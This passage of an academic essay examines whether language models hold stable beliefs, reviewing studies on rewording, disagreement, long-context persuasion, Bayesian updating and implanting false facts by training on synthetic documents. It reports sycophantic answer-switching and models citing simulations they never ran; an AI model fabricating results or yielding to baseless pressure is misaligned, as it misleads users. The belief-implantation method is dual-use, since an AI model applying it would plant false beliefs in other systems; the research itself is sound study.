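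This matters because many of the suppositions are about invented things. Of the statements they didn't disbelieve, the models suspended judgment on about a third in Medical Indications, about half in City Locations and 60% in Word Definitions. By Cooper and Cantwell's rule, "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India" is true. If the strange names lower the probability the probe gives to that sentence being true, the model's belief about Surat will seem unstable for reasons unrelated to Surat.

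The researchers also tried an estimator that includes the division, which they call Joint-to-Conditional. They give the model the sentence "x and P", and a probe estimates the probability of each of the nine combinations of True, False and Neither. They then calculate

Pr(P | x) = Pr(P is true and x isn't false) / Pr(P is true or false, and x isn't false)

In the example, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, as it should be.

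With this estimator, most scores are close to 1 in all three domains. A coherent believer should score roughly this high, since most of the suppositions are about some other city, drug or word, and supposing something irrelevant doesn't change a probability. But the scores are high partly because the estimator compares divided probabilities with an undivided threshold, which makes the test easier to pass. Another fault is that the estimator gives different estimates for "x and P" and "P and x", although a coherent person gives them the same probability.

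The two estimators rank the stability of a model's beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 across the three domains. Dies and colleagues conclude that the ranking is more reliable than the scores, which seems right. Both estimators could still share an error, because x comes first in both kinds of sentence. A support vector machine, a different kind of probe, gave broadly similar results, but a simpler probe based on average activations reproduced them less well.

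### Expressing doubt to the model

Dies and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how a model answers questions, which they shouldn't if they reflect only the quirks of the probes. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times without giving a reason, for example with "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer had changed.

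On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for drugs and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval was above zero in 11 combinations, below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. With the Joint-to-Conditional estimator, the less stable beliefs moved more in 26 combinations.

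This is modest evidence that the scores reflect something about the models themselves. Thirty out of 36 is weaker evidence than it would be if the experiments were independent, because the models received the same statements and many belong to the same families. The measure of movement counts both increases and decreases in the probability of the original answer, so a model could move a lot by becoming more confident in that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that it is easier to talk a model out of its less stable beliefs. It also doesn't test supposition directly, because "I'm not convinced" doesn't give the model anything to suppose.

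Dies and colleagues also warn against treating stability as a goal, because a model that held on to a false claim whatever it learned would have a very stable belief. They add that their measure gives every supposition equal weight, however irrelevant, and that the differences between domains depend partly on which other statements each list included. Richer claims would be harder to test, because a single sentence can contain several propositions or depend on its context.

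### Treating invented statements as true

A more direct approach is to give a model new claims and see which of its answers change. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did this with 21 models and the same three domains. They call their framework P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither, then asked again after giving it a list of 100 invented statements. They counted a retraction when the model called the statement true the first time but not the second.

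Some of the invented statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others were about things with computer-generated names, like Norminsk, that the models had probably never encountered. These are the median retraction rates for two of the domains:

| Statements on the list | City Locations | Word Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Generated names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
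| Generated names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, using only claims that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The difference between generated names and fiction was smaller in Medical Indications. The researchers found a similar overall pattern when they used shorter lists, and when they compared the answers with those given after a list of true statements instead of after no list.

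These rates are surprisingly high, because someone who accepted 100 claims about places like Norminsk would have no reason to stop believing that Surat is in India. If we take the models' answers at face value, about half of their beliefs about cities didn't survive irrelevant information. A belief this fragile isn't stable in any useful sense, let alone in Leitgeb's stricter one.

But the answers may be to different questions. The prompt lists the invented statements and then asks whether the next statement is correct, without asking the model to suppose anything. A person who had just read 100 sentences about nonexistent cities might well wonder whether the question was still about the real world. If she answered "neither true nor false" for that reason, Dies and colleagues would count it as a retraction, though she hadn't changed her mind about Surat. It would help to repeat the experiment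 with a prompt that explicitly asks about the real world.

The researchers also tried to measure retractions inside the models. They retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true and checked which true statements it no longer classified as true. Retraction rates were now below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words. For cities, fiction caused more retractions than generated names did, the reverse of the result with prompts.

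Retraining changes only the probe. The model reads "Surat is in India" by itself both times and produces the same activations. The low rates therefore measure how well a probe can still pick out the true statements after learning that some invented ones are true. They don't show what happens when the model itself takes the invented ones as given, so they can't show that the models kept their beliefs and merely answered differently. The results also depend on the choice of probe. When the researchers labelled random noise as true, a probe based on average activations lost between about 30% and nearly all of the true statements, which they attribute to the probe rather than the models.

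To find out what kinds of statements the models retracted, Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements by their activations, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 suggest what each group had in common, and reviewed its suggestions. Rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were a common theme in 15 of the 21 models, technical terms in 12 and ambiguous names in 10. Another theme was doubtful classifications such as "A violin is a string", which the dataset counts as true. It isn't clear that a model should keep agreeing with such statements.

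## Answers under rewording, disagreement and implanted facts

A model that reads 100 invented statements and then stops agreeing that Surat is in India may have changed its mind, or it may have interpreted the question differently. The same doubt arises if a model that dates the Battle of Agincourt to 1415 gives another date when someone rewords the question, when a user tells it that it is wrong, or after more training on documents that put the battle in 1515. If only the wording changed, the model had no reason to change its answer, so it is doubtful that it believed the first one. A change after an objection or new training is weaker evidence against belief, because people who believe something can also find out that they were wrong.

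### Rewording the question

On Weatherson's 2024 definition, an answer that depends on the wording of the question counts against belief. Suppose a model answers "1415" to "When was Agincourt fought?" but "1420" to "In what year did the Battle of Agincourt take place?" If we add "Supposing it was in 1415" to either question, any competent reader will answer "1415". The supposition changes the model's answer to the second question from "1420" to "1415", so the model doesn't believe that the battle was in 1415 while it is considering that question.

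Consistent answers alone don't show belief under this definition. Erwin declines to bet the future of humanity on the battle having been in 1415, however the offer is worded, yet he doesn't count as believing that date while he considers the bet.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested how much wording matters to 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open models with up to 32 billion weights. They had a language model reword questions from four standard tests and used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. People then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions, and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both asked exactly the same thing. The researchers also turned off the random choice of tokens, so any difference in the answers came from the wording. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

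| Test | Correct on the original wording | Correct by majority vote across wordings | Questions with mixed grades across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 38% | 38% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common mistakes) | 76% | 75% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 94% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94% | 91% | 8% |

Rewording the hard factual questions barely changed GPT-4.1's score, because it lost about as many right answers as it gained. But its grade varied with the wording on 30% of the questions. The highest such figure for any model was 48%, for the smallest model on school mathematics.

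Some of this inconsistency is weaker evidence against belief than it seems, because a model can get mixed grades without contradicting itself. The researchers graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that gives the right date once and declines to answer the next time gets two different grades. But two different wrong dates get the same grade, which hides a contradiction. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and counted how many different options models chose across six wordings of each question. On average, models chose two or more for 15% to 30% of the questions, so real contradictions are fairly common.

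In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), responses seem more stable under rewording, at least in their general meaning. Across 42 models, open-ended responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, and rewording the prompt lowered this only to 0.78. The measure compares the general meaning of whole responses, so two essays on Agincourt could be rated very similar and still give different dates.

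When models got a question wrong in its original wording, they often got it right in at least one other. Faghih and colleagues infer that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it inconsistently. This is plausible, but more wordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly. To recover the missing knowledge, Faghih and colleagues had models reword each question before answering, and six of the seven models gave more correct answers. However, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined far fewer questions, which looks more like increased guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovery, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers barely increased.

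Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated inconsistency. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

### Information available for some questions only

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer an alternative to saying that someone who answers inconsistently has no belief. They describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. We can't explain his first answer if we say that he doesn't believe she lives there, or his failure to answer the second question if we say simply that he does.

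Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify which information is available to a person for which purpose. They compare a phone book sorted by name with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the one sorted by number is much use to somebody who has a number and wants the name. Even people with good memories can have information that is readily available for one purpose but not for another. Most people need a while to think of an English word ending in "mt", although they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it.

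Weatherson's definition describes Jack similarly. While Jack is trying to remember who lives in 23-H, supposing that Beatrice lives there would give him the answer, so he doesn't believe that she lives there. When he is only thinking about where Beatrice lives, he does believe it. But if he is interested in both questions at once, Weatherson has to say that he lacks the belief, while Elga and Rayo can say that he has the information for one purpose and not the other. Their description is better, just as it was better to say that Nadia believed, for the purpose of her walk, that the shop was open.

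Fragmentation can explain too much, though. If we treat every wording as a separate purpose, we can describe any set of answers, but we can't predict how the model will answer a wording that nobody has tried. We would only be listing its answers, as the programmers of Block's machine did. Elga and Rayo recognise this danger and want to divide purposes finely enough to account for what a person does, but coarsely enough to keep the description systematic. Jack's case meets this standard because he can go from names to apartments but not from apartments to names. To defend fragmentation for GPT-4.1, we would need to find a similar pattern in the wordings it answers correctly.

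*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of limited access. A mind may be divided into several states of information, or it may have trouble processing its representations. Faghih and colleagues' explanation, that models retrieve knowledge inconsistently, sounds closer to the second. Someone who thinks of beliefs as stored representations could then say that the model believes throughout that the battle was in 1415 but sometimes fails to access that belief.

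Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a fragmented person as having a separate set of credences for each kind of choice. They argue that rationality often requires her to think in ways that make her state of mind more unified. Models become more consistent when they reason at length, which would fit this picture, but the improvement could also come from correcting careless mistakes.

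### When someone disagrees

An objection can be a good reason to change an answer. If a historian tells Nadia that she has the wrong date for a battle, she should probably change her mind, and doing so doesn't show that she never believed the old date. To judge whether a change of mind is reasonable, we need to know how reliable the objector is. The objections in Dies and colleagues' challenge test gave models no reason for doubt.

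In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how advice affects whether a language model changes its answer. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, on questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. Then they either gave it no advice or told it that another model, which they had made up, agreed or disagreed with its answer. They also told it what percentage of the time the other model was right. They showed Gemma its original answer in some trials and hid it in others.

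We can calculate how a Bayesian would react. Suppose she is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Her confidence in her original answer should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

She should be less confident but keep her answer. In general, she should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than her own confidence. When its original answer was hidden, Gemma switched much more readily:

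| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if her confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so Gemma should have ignored that adviser. Some of the switching was not a response to advice, since Gemma also sometimes changed its answer when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden. This happened because it chose its tokens partly at random and the prompt had changed. But opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

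Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see it. After opposing advice, it switched in 85% of cases when its answer was hidden, but in only 39% when the answer was visible. It never switched when its answer was visible and there was no opposing advice. Attributing the visible answer to another model removed this effect. GPT-4o was also more likely to keep a visible answer, and it was too sensitive to opposing advice.

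Kumaran and colleagues compare this stubbornness with findings about people. In one earlier experiment, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the choice they had just made. But people often give extra weight to information that supports their choice, whereas Gemma gave extra weight to information against its choice. The comparison can't be exact, because researchers can't make a person forget her own answer.

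Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with other people's opinions, can't fully explain why Gemma changed its answers, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. This argument isn't decisive, since a sycophantic model has little to change when others already agree with it. A better argument is that Gemma was less likely to change an answer when it was more confident in it or could see that it had given it. Still, the researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to advice in general.

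*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) combines rewording with pressure. After Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o answered a question, the researchers asked it again in different words and added "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". If the rewordings are the same and a model changes its answer more often after "You are wrong" than after "Think again", the extra changes are a response to the objection.

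On Weatherson's view, even a baseless objection can make someone lose a belief, by getting her interested in how likely she is to be right. But she would then say that her answer was probably right, not switch to the other one. So a change of interests doesn't explain Gemma's behaviour.

Leitgeb's condition applies more directly, because a person can suppose that an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with her. If her credence starts at 0.8 and the threshold r is 1/2, her belief survives that supposition, since her credence falls only to 0.63. If Gemma reacts to supposing disagreement as it reacts to being told of it, many of its judgments about latitude would not survive. This supposition concerns evidence that a model might actually get, unlike the ones that combined the shop with coin tosses.

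### Long conversations and long books

Models also change their answers over longer exchanges. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, the rate rose to 73%. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 25% and 27%.

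These numbers are harder to interpret than Gemma's. There is no agreed way to calculate how much a good argument about a moral dilemma should change someone's view, and a person who never changed her mind in such a debate might be unreasonable. We would also have to subtract the changes that happen when a model just answers the question again.

Geng and colleagues also asked models about 51 political issues before and after the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its position in 27% of cases after reading material from the opposing side, and GPT-5 in 13.5%. The changes were generally toward the politics of the text. Because a text can give good reasons to change a position, the researchers tested whether the relevant passages caused the changes. In a smaller experiment with selected conservative texts, they blanked out the 200 sentences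 closest in meaning to each issue, and Grok 4's answers still shifted in 90% of cases.

They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. If so, the model may be adopting the outlook of whatever it has just read, which is a poor way to revise beliefs. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, its answers shifted in 77% of cases, so a little specific information seems to have been nearly enough to produce the changes. A book can also support a view on gun control through general claims about liberty, without mentioning guns. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the changes were reasonable. It also tests what models do after reading claims, not after supposing them.

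### Facts implanted by training

The most direct way to test whether a model counts the centuries since Agincourt from the date 1415 is to change the date stored in the network. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 24 false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

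For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried prompting the original model to treat the claim as true, and editing its weights directly.

The researchers tested the models on tasks that depended on an implanted claim without mentioning it. For the claim about cakes, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery and estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. The retrained models generally used the implanted claims, except for some of the most absurd claims. Models whose weights had been edited directly often repeated part of a claim but failed to connect it with anything else.

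This is good evidence that a single piece of information came to affect many of the retrained model's answers, unlike in Block's machine. The evidence would be stronger if the documents had left out the consequences the researchers tested. The background story for each claim included some of its implications, so the model may have memorised a few of the answers.

The models given the convincing prompt also did well on these tasks. But when the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the retrained ones mostly kept it. Similarly, when a prompt openly told the original model to pretend that the claim was true, the model answered ordinary questions as if it were, but did so much less when the researchers asked it to examine its reasoning. A model that is only supposing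 something can therefore give the same answers to many questions as one that believes it.

This result also makes it less likely that the retrained models were only pretending. To test this further, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the models no longer answered as if the claim were true. By these tests, then, a model can be trained to give false answers without coming to believe them.

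The retrained models also defended most of their claims through four rounds of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, and often argued back. Gemma, by contrast, readily followed an adviser no better than chance. This may be because Gemma was often unsure about its latitudes, whereas the retrained models had been trained on thousands of documents supporting each claim.

A person who found 450°F in thousands of apparently independent textbooks should probably believe it, so it may have been reasonable for the models to accept it too. However, training still implanted the more plausible claims when every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A reasonable reader would have taken these warnings into account, and the models could recognise them when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. But an irrational belief is still a belief, as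 with Stubbie's trust in his street directory on hikes.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, designed to detect any difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements, found one for most claims but not for the most plausible ones. These differences don't show that the models disbelieved the claims, because the training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

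The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The idea of fragmentation is useful here because the difference follows a pattern, with the false law available for solving problems and the true one for criticising texts. This lets us predict how the model will handle a new problem or text, which we can't do for a model whose answers vary with every small change of wording.

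In one additional experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave retrained models a prompt asserting the claim that training had already implanted. This comes close to Weatherson's comparison between a question and the same question with p taken as given. If a model believes the claim, the prompt should not change its answers. The prompt made little difference to how often the models' answers fitted the more plausible falsehoods. But it made their answers fit the most absurd ones significantly less often, so those answers were not stable.

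The prompt asserts the claim instead of asking the model to suppose it, which might make an absurd claim seem more suspicious. An unchanged total score also doesn't guarantee unchanged answers, since GPT-4.1 kept the same score on SimpleQA while its grades on individual questions varied. To test stability properly, researchers could ask the retrained model for the bakery's maintenance budget, then ask again after telling it to suppose that cakes bake at 450°F, and once more after telling it to suppose that they bake at 350°F. If the model believes the implanted claim of 450°F, only the 350°F supposition should change its estimate.

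## Whether language models update and act on what they say

An estimate of a bakery's budget is an answer, so it is relevant to Weatherson's 2024 definition. His 2005 definition is about preferences, and it treats supposing something as conditionalising on it. That definition can be applied to a language model only if the model has probabilities that change as Bayes' theorem requires and makes choices that depend on them.

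### Updating on a single sentence

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that a model gives to the next words of a text. One of their examples is about a speaker's favourite author. They took three measurements, each from a separate copy of the model:

1. For the prior, they measured how probable the model made "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to "My favourite author is".
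2. For the likelihood, they put one of the names in the text and measured how probable the model made the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" after it.
3. For the posterior, they put that sentence first and measured the probabilities of the two names again.

Suppose the model initially makes Shakespeare three times as probable as Austen, and makes the sentence about social observers four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio between the two authors should change by a factor of four, which puts Austen ahead by 4 to 3. Imran and colleagues compared the logarithms of the required and actual factors in 6,460 cases. These are some of their results:

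| Model | Weights (billions) | Correlation between required and actual changes | Slope (1 is ideal) | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models generally had higher correlations, but every model updated too little. At a slope of 0.46, a model that should update by a factor of four updates by a factor of about 1.9, so Shakespeare would still be ahead. Even the largest models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

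The correlation doesn't penalise a model for moving too little, since one that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues think this may be why Lukas Fluri and others, who measured errors instead, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Random noise in the measured likelihoods may also partly explain the low slopes, because it would flatten the slope even for a model that updated correctly.

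All these models were only pre-trained, and the largest had about 15 billion weights. Their probabilities are predictions of what a speaker will write, and Imran and colleagues leave open whether these probabilities guide action. Language models can also update too much. Gemma, which had further training, updated more than twice as much as it should have when an adviser disagreed with it.

### Updating with time to reason

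Nadia could probably not work out 0.76 / 0.95 without stopping to think, and the models in that study could not reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models with and without such reasoning. In their main task, a model has to identify a protein as one of eight invented types. The prompt gives the prior and the exact probability of each experimental result for each type. After each of up to six experiments, the model states its new probabilities.

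Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged from the correct probabilities. By the end, the probability they gave the true type was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the correct probabilities. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone. Models' responses mentioned the need for a simulation and sometimes gave results from one that the model had not run. When the researchers let Gemini run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

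This shows that models can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers in a prompt, but people can do the same in a statistics exam without conditionalising their own credences. Another task, a game of twenty questions about animals, is more relevant because the researchers calculated the correct probabilities from the model's own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped in this task too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

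Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts. A film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than a rating of at least 90%, so a model that forecasts otherwise is open to a sure loss. When models gave related forecasts in separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of error. When they gave the forecasts in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This is a reason to attribute credences to a conversation rather than to the whole network. But a model that can see its earlier forecasts may just be choosing new numbers to fit them.

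*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a correlation like Imran and colleagues' to study games in which a model has to work out what kind of opponent it faces. The models' updates became less Bayesian as the games went on. In early rounds, the updates in their internal states were much closer to what Bayes' theorem prescribes than the updates they stated.

A Bayesian also can't expect her credence to drift in a particular direction. If Nadia expects to be more confident tomorrow that the shop is open, she should already be more confident today. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models violated this condition on simulated data. Developers may be able to train some of these faults away. Linlu Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to update in a more Bayesian way, using a method they call Bayesian teaching.

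### Sixteen questions about the same case

If a model has a credence that a patient has kidney disease, that credence should affect the probability it states, whether it recommends a test, and which bets it accepts. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could account for all three.

The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a real patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second area, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and decided whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it read descriptions of social science experiments and predicted their results.

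For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as a range and in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve set terms for the decision in three equivalent ways. For example, a model should screen a patient whose probability of disease is at least one third if:

- the prompt tells it to screen at a probability of one third or more,
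- missing a case costs twice as much as an unnecessary test, or
- screening is replaced by a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she isn't.

They repeated this for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Their statistical model assumes that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" to any decision depends on z by the formula

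log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z)

where each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive. A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is important, because with no limit on the formula a single number could encode any pattern of answers at all. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the stated probabilities.

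For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for z instead of one didn't improve the predictions, so there was no evidence that a second quantity affected the answers.

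The predictions for the best models remained accurate for areas and kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the formula. The probability that a model stated also predicted z well. In the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The strongest models hardly did this. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can be described as having degrees of belief, though the models may not hold them as probabilities.

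They claim that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, at least in single decisions about yes-or-no matters. They don't conclude that any model literally believes anything. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief, and that whatever plays the role of belief in a model may be very different from what plays it in people.

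An interpretationist would already give this considerable weight. But the models had instructions to reason before answering, so a model may have estimated the probability anew each time and based its answer on that estimate. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. A model therefore works out at least part of z during a conversation rather than storing it in its weights.

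The number z is also a credence, not an outright belief. A model that screens a patient because it estimates a 12% chance that she has kidney disease hasn't ruled out that she has it or that she doesn't.

### When statements and choices disagree

A model's decisions can reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but recommends treatment for only one. If, across many such cases, the patients it recommends for treatment are ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its recommendations reflect a difference in risk that its stated probabilities don't.

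In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four medical tasks with four models. They also checked whether the models shifted towards the choices that suit ill patients when they stated a higher probability of illness. These tests don't assume particular utilities or that the model always picks the best option.

In all 16 combinations of task and model, the choices contained information about the patients that the stated probabilities left out, though often only a little. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices clearly moved in the right direction with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated this condition in only one.

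Yamin and colleagues warn that passing means only that the tests did not show a model's statements to be false. I think the tests are weaker still for yes-or-no conditions such as heart disease, because there they depend on the order of the stated probabilities, not their size. A model that always reported the square of its credence, so that 0.5 came out as 0.25, would pass as easily as one that reported its actual credence.

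They also compared each model's overall probability for a disease with the average of its probabilities given further facts about the patient. The two should be equal, but usually weren't. Some models whose choices fit their stated probabilities still gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways to make a bad decision. Suppose a patient's true chance of illness is 30% and a doctor should treat when the chance is 20% or more. A model that estimates 10% and doesn't treat is acting correctly on a wrong probability, while one that estimates 30% and still doesn't treat is failing to act on the right one.

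With simple data, GPT-5.5 made neither mistake if it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its probabilities. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, so that it only had to compare costs, it chose correctly in just 87% to 90% of cases.

Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities much more than its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding it for good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the probabilities. This counts somewhat against the claim that the stated probabilities are the credences behind the model's choices, because improving a credence should improve the choices that depend on it. The model made better use of a probability it had just stated when it could see that probability.

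A similar gap can appear when models bet. According to Sun and colleagues, Arka Pal and others found that models with well-calibrated confidence did not always act consistently with it. (Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.) Smolin and Wilder's more favourable results suggest that the gap is narrower in the most capable models, though all of their prompts allowed the models to reason.

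### Two explanations for every choice

Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a patient is ill, but declines a bet that wins two points if she is ill and loses one if she is healthy. If points are all that matter to it, it should accept. One explanation is that its real credence is 0.25 and its statement is wrong. But perhaps its credence is 0.6 and it cares 4.5 times as much about points when the patient is healthy, say because training has made it especially averse to false alarms. These are the expected utilities of accepting three bets:

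| Bet | Credence 0.25, all points matter equally | Credence 0.6, points matter 4.5 times as much if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Win 2 if ill, lose 1 if healthy | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −0.6 |
| Win 4 if ill, lose 1 if healthy | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 0.6 |
| Win 2 if healthy, lose 1 if ill | 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 | 0.4 × 2 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3 |

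Both explanations predict that the model will decline the first bet and accept the others. More bets wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because every bet is worth exactly 2.4 times as much on the second as on the first. Ramsey's method avoids this identification problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same to someone whichever way the facts turn out.

The problem affects what the model believes on Weatherson's 2005 definition. Suppose the first bet is the only one on offer. The model declines it, and would also decline it on the supposition that the patient is healthy. To believe that she is healthy, the model then needs only a credence above 1/2 that she is. Given the credences in the table, that figure is 0.75 on the first explanation and 0.4 on the second. So the model believes that she is healthy only on the first explanation, although it would make the same choices on both.

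Researchers deal with this by fixing either the model's probabilities or its costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks models for probabilities and infers which costs would explain their decisions. This works only if the models use the probabilities they state when they decide. Sun and colleagues instead state the costs in the prompt, which works only if the model adopts them. They report that the revealed-preferences paper found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences.

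Offering a model rewards for honest probabilities may not help either. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, the speaker admits that a model might not react to a scoring rule in a prompt, since it doesn't experience rewards as a person does.

Yamin and colleagues allow almost any utilities, as long as they depend only on the choice and on whether the patient is ill. Without this limit, we could explain a model's decision to test everyone over 60 by a preference for testing people over 60, and we would not need to assume that it has any opinion about their health. The limit is reasonable, but it is an assumption about what counts as a belief, and no observed choice could establish it.

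### What a direct test would involve

A direct test of the 2005 definition would compare a model's choices with and without a supposition. An AI agent could face a version of Nadia's choice, in which it has to send a courier for bread and can ring the shop first. Researchers could give the agent her utilities as the score for its task and then:

1. have it choose many times, in new conversations, between sending the courier at once and ringing first;
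2. have it choose again on the supposition that the shop is open, and on an irrelevant supposition, to allow for the effect of extra words;
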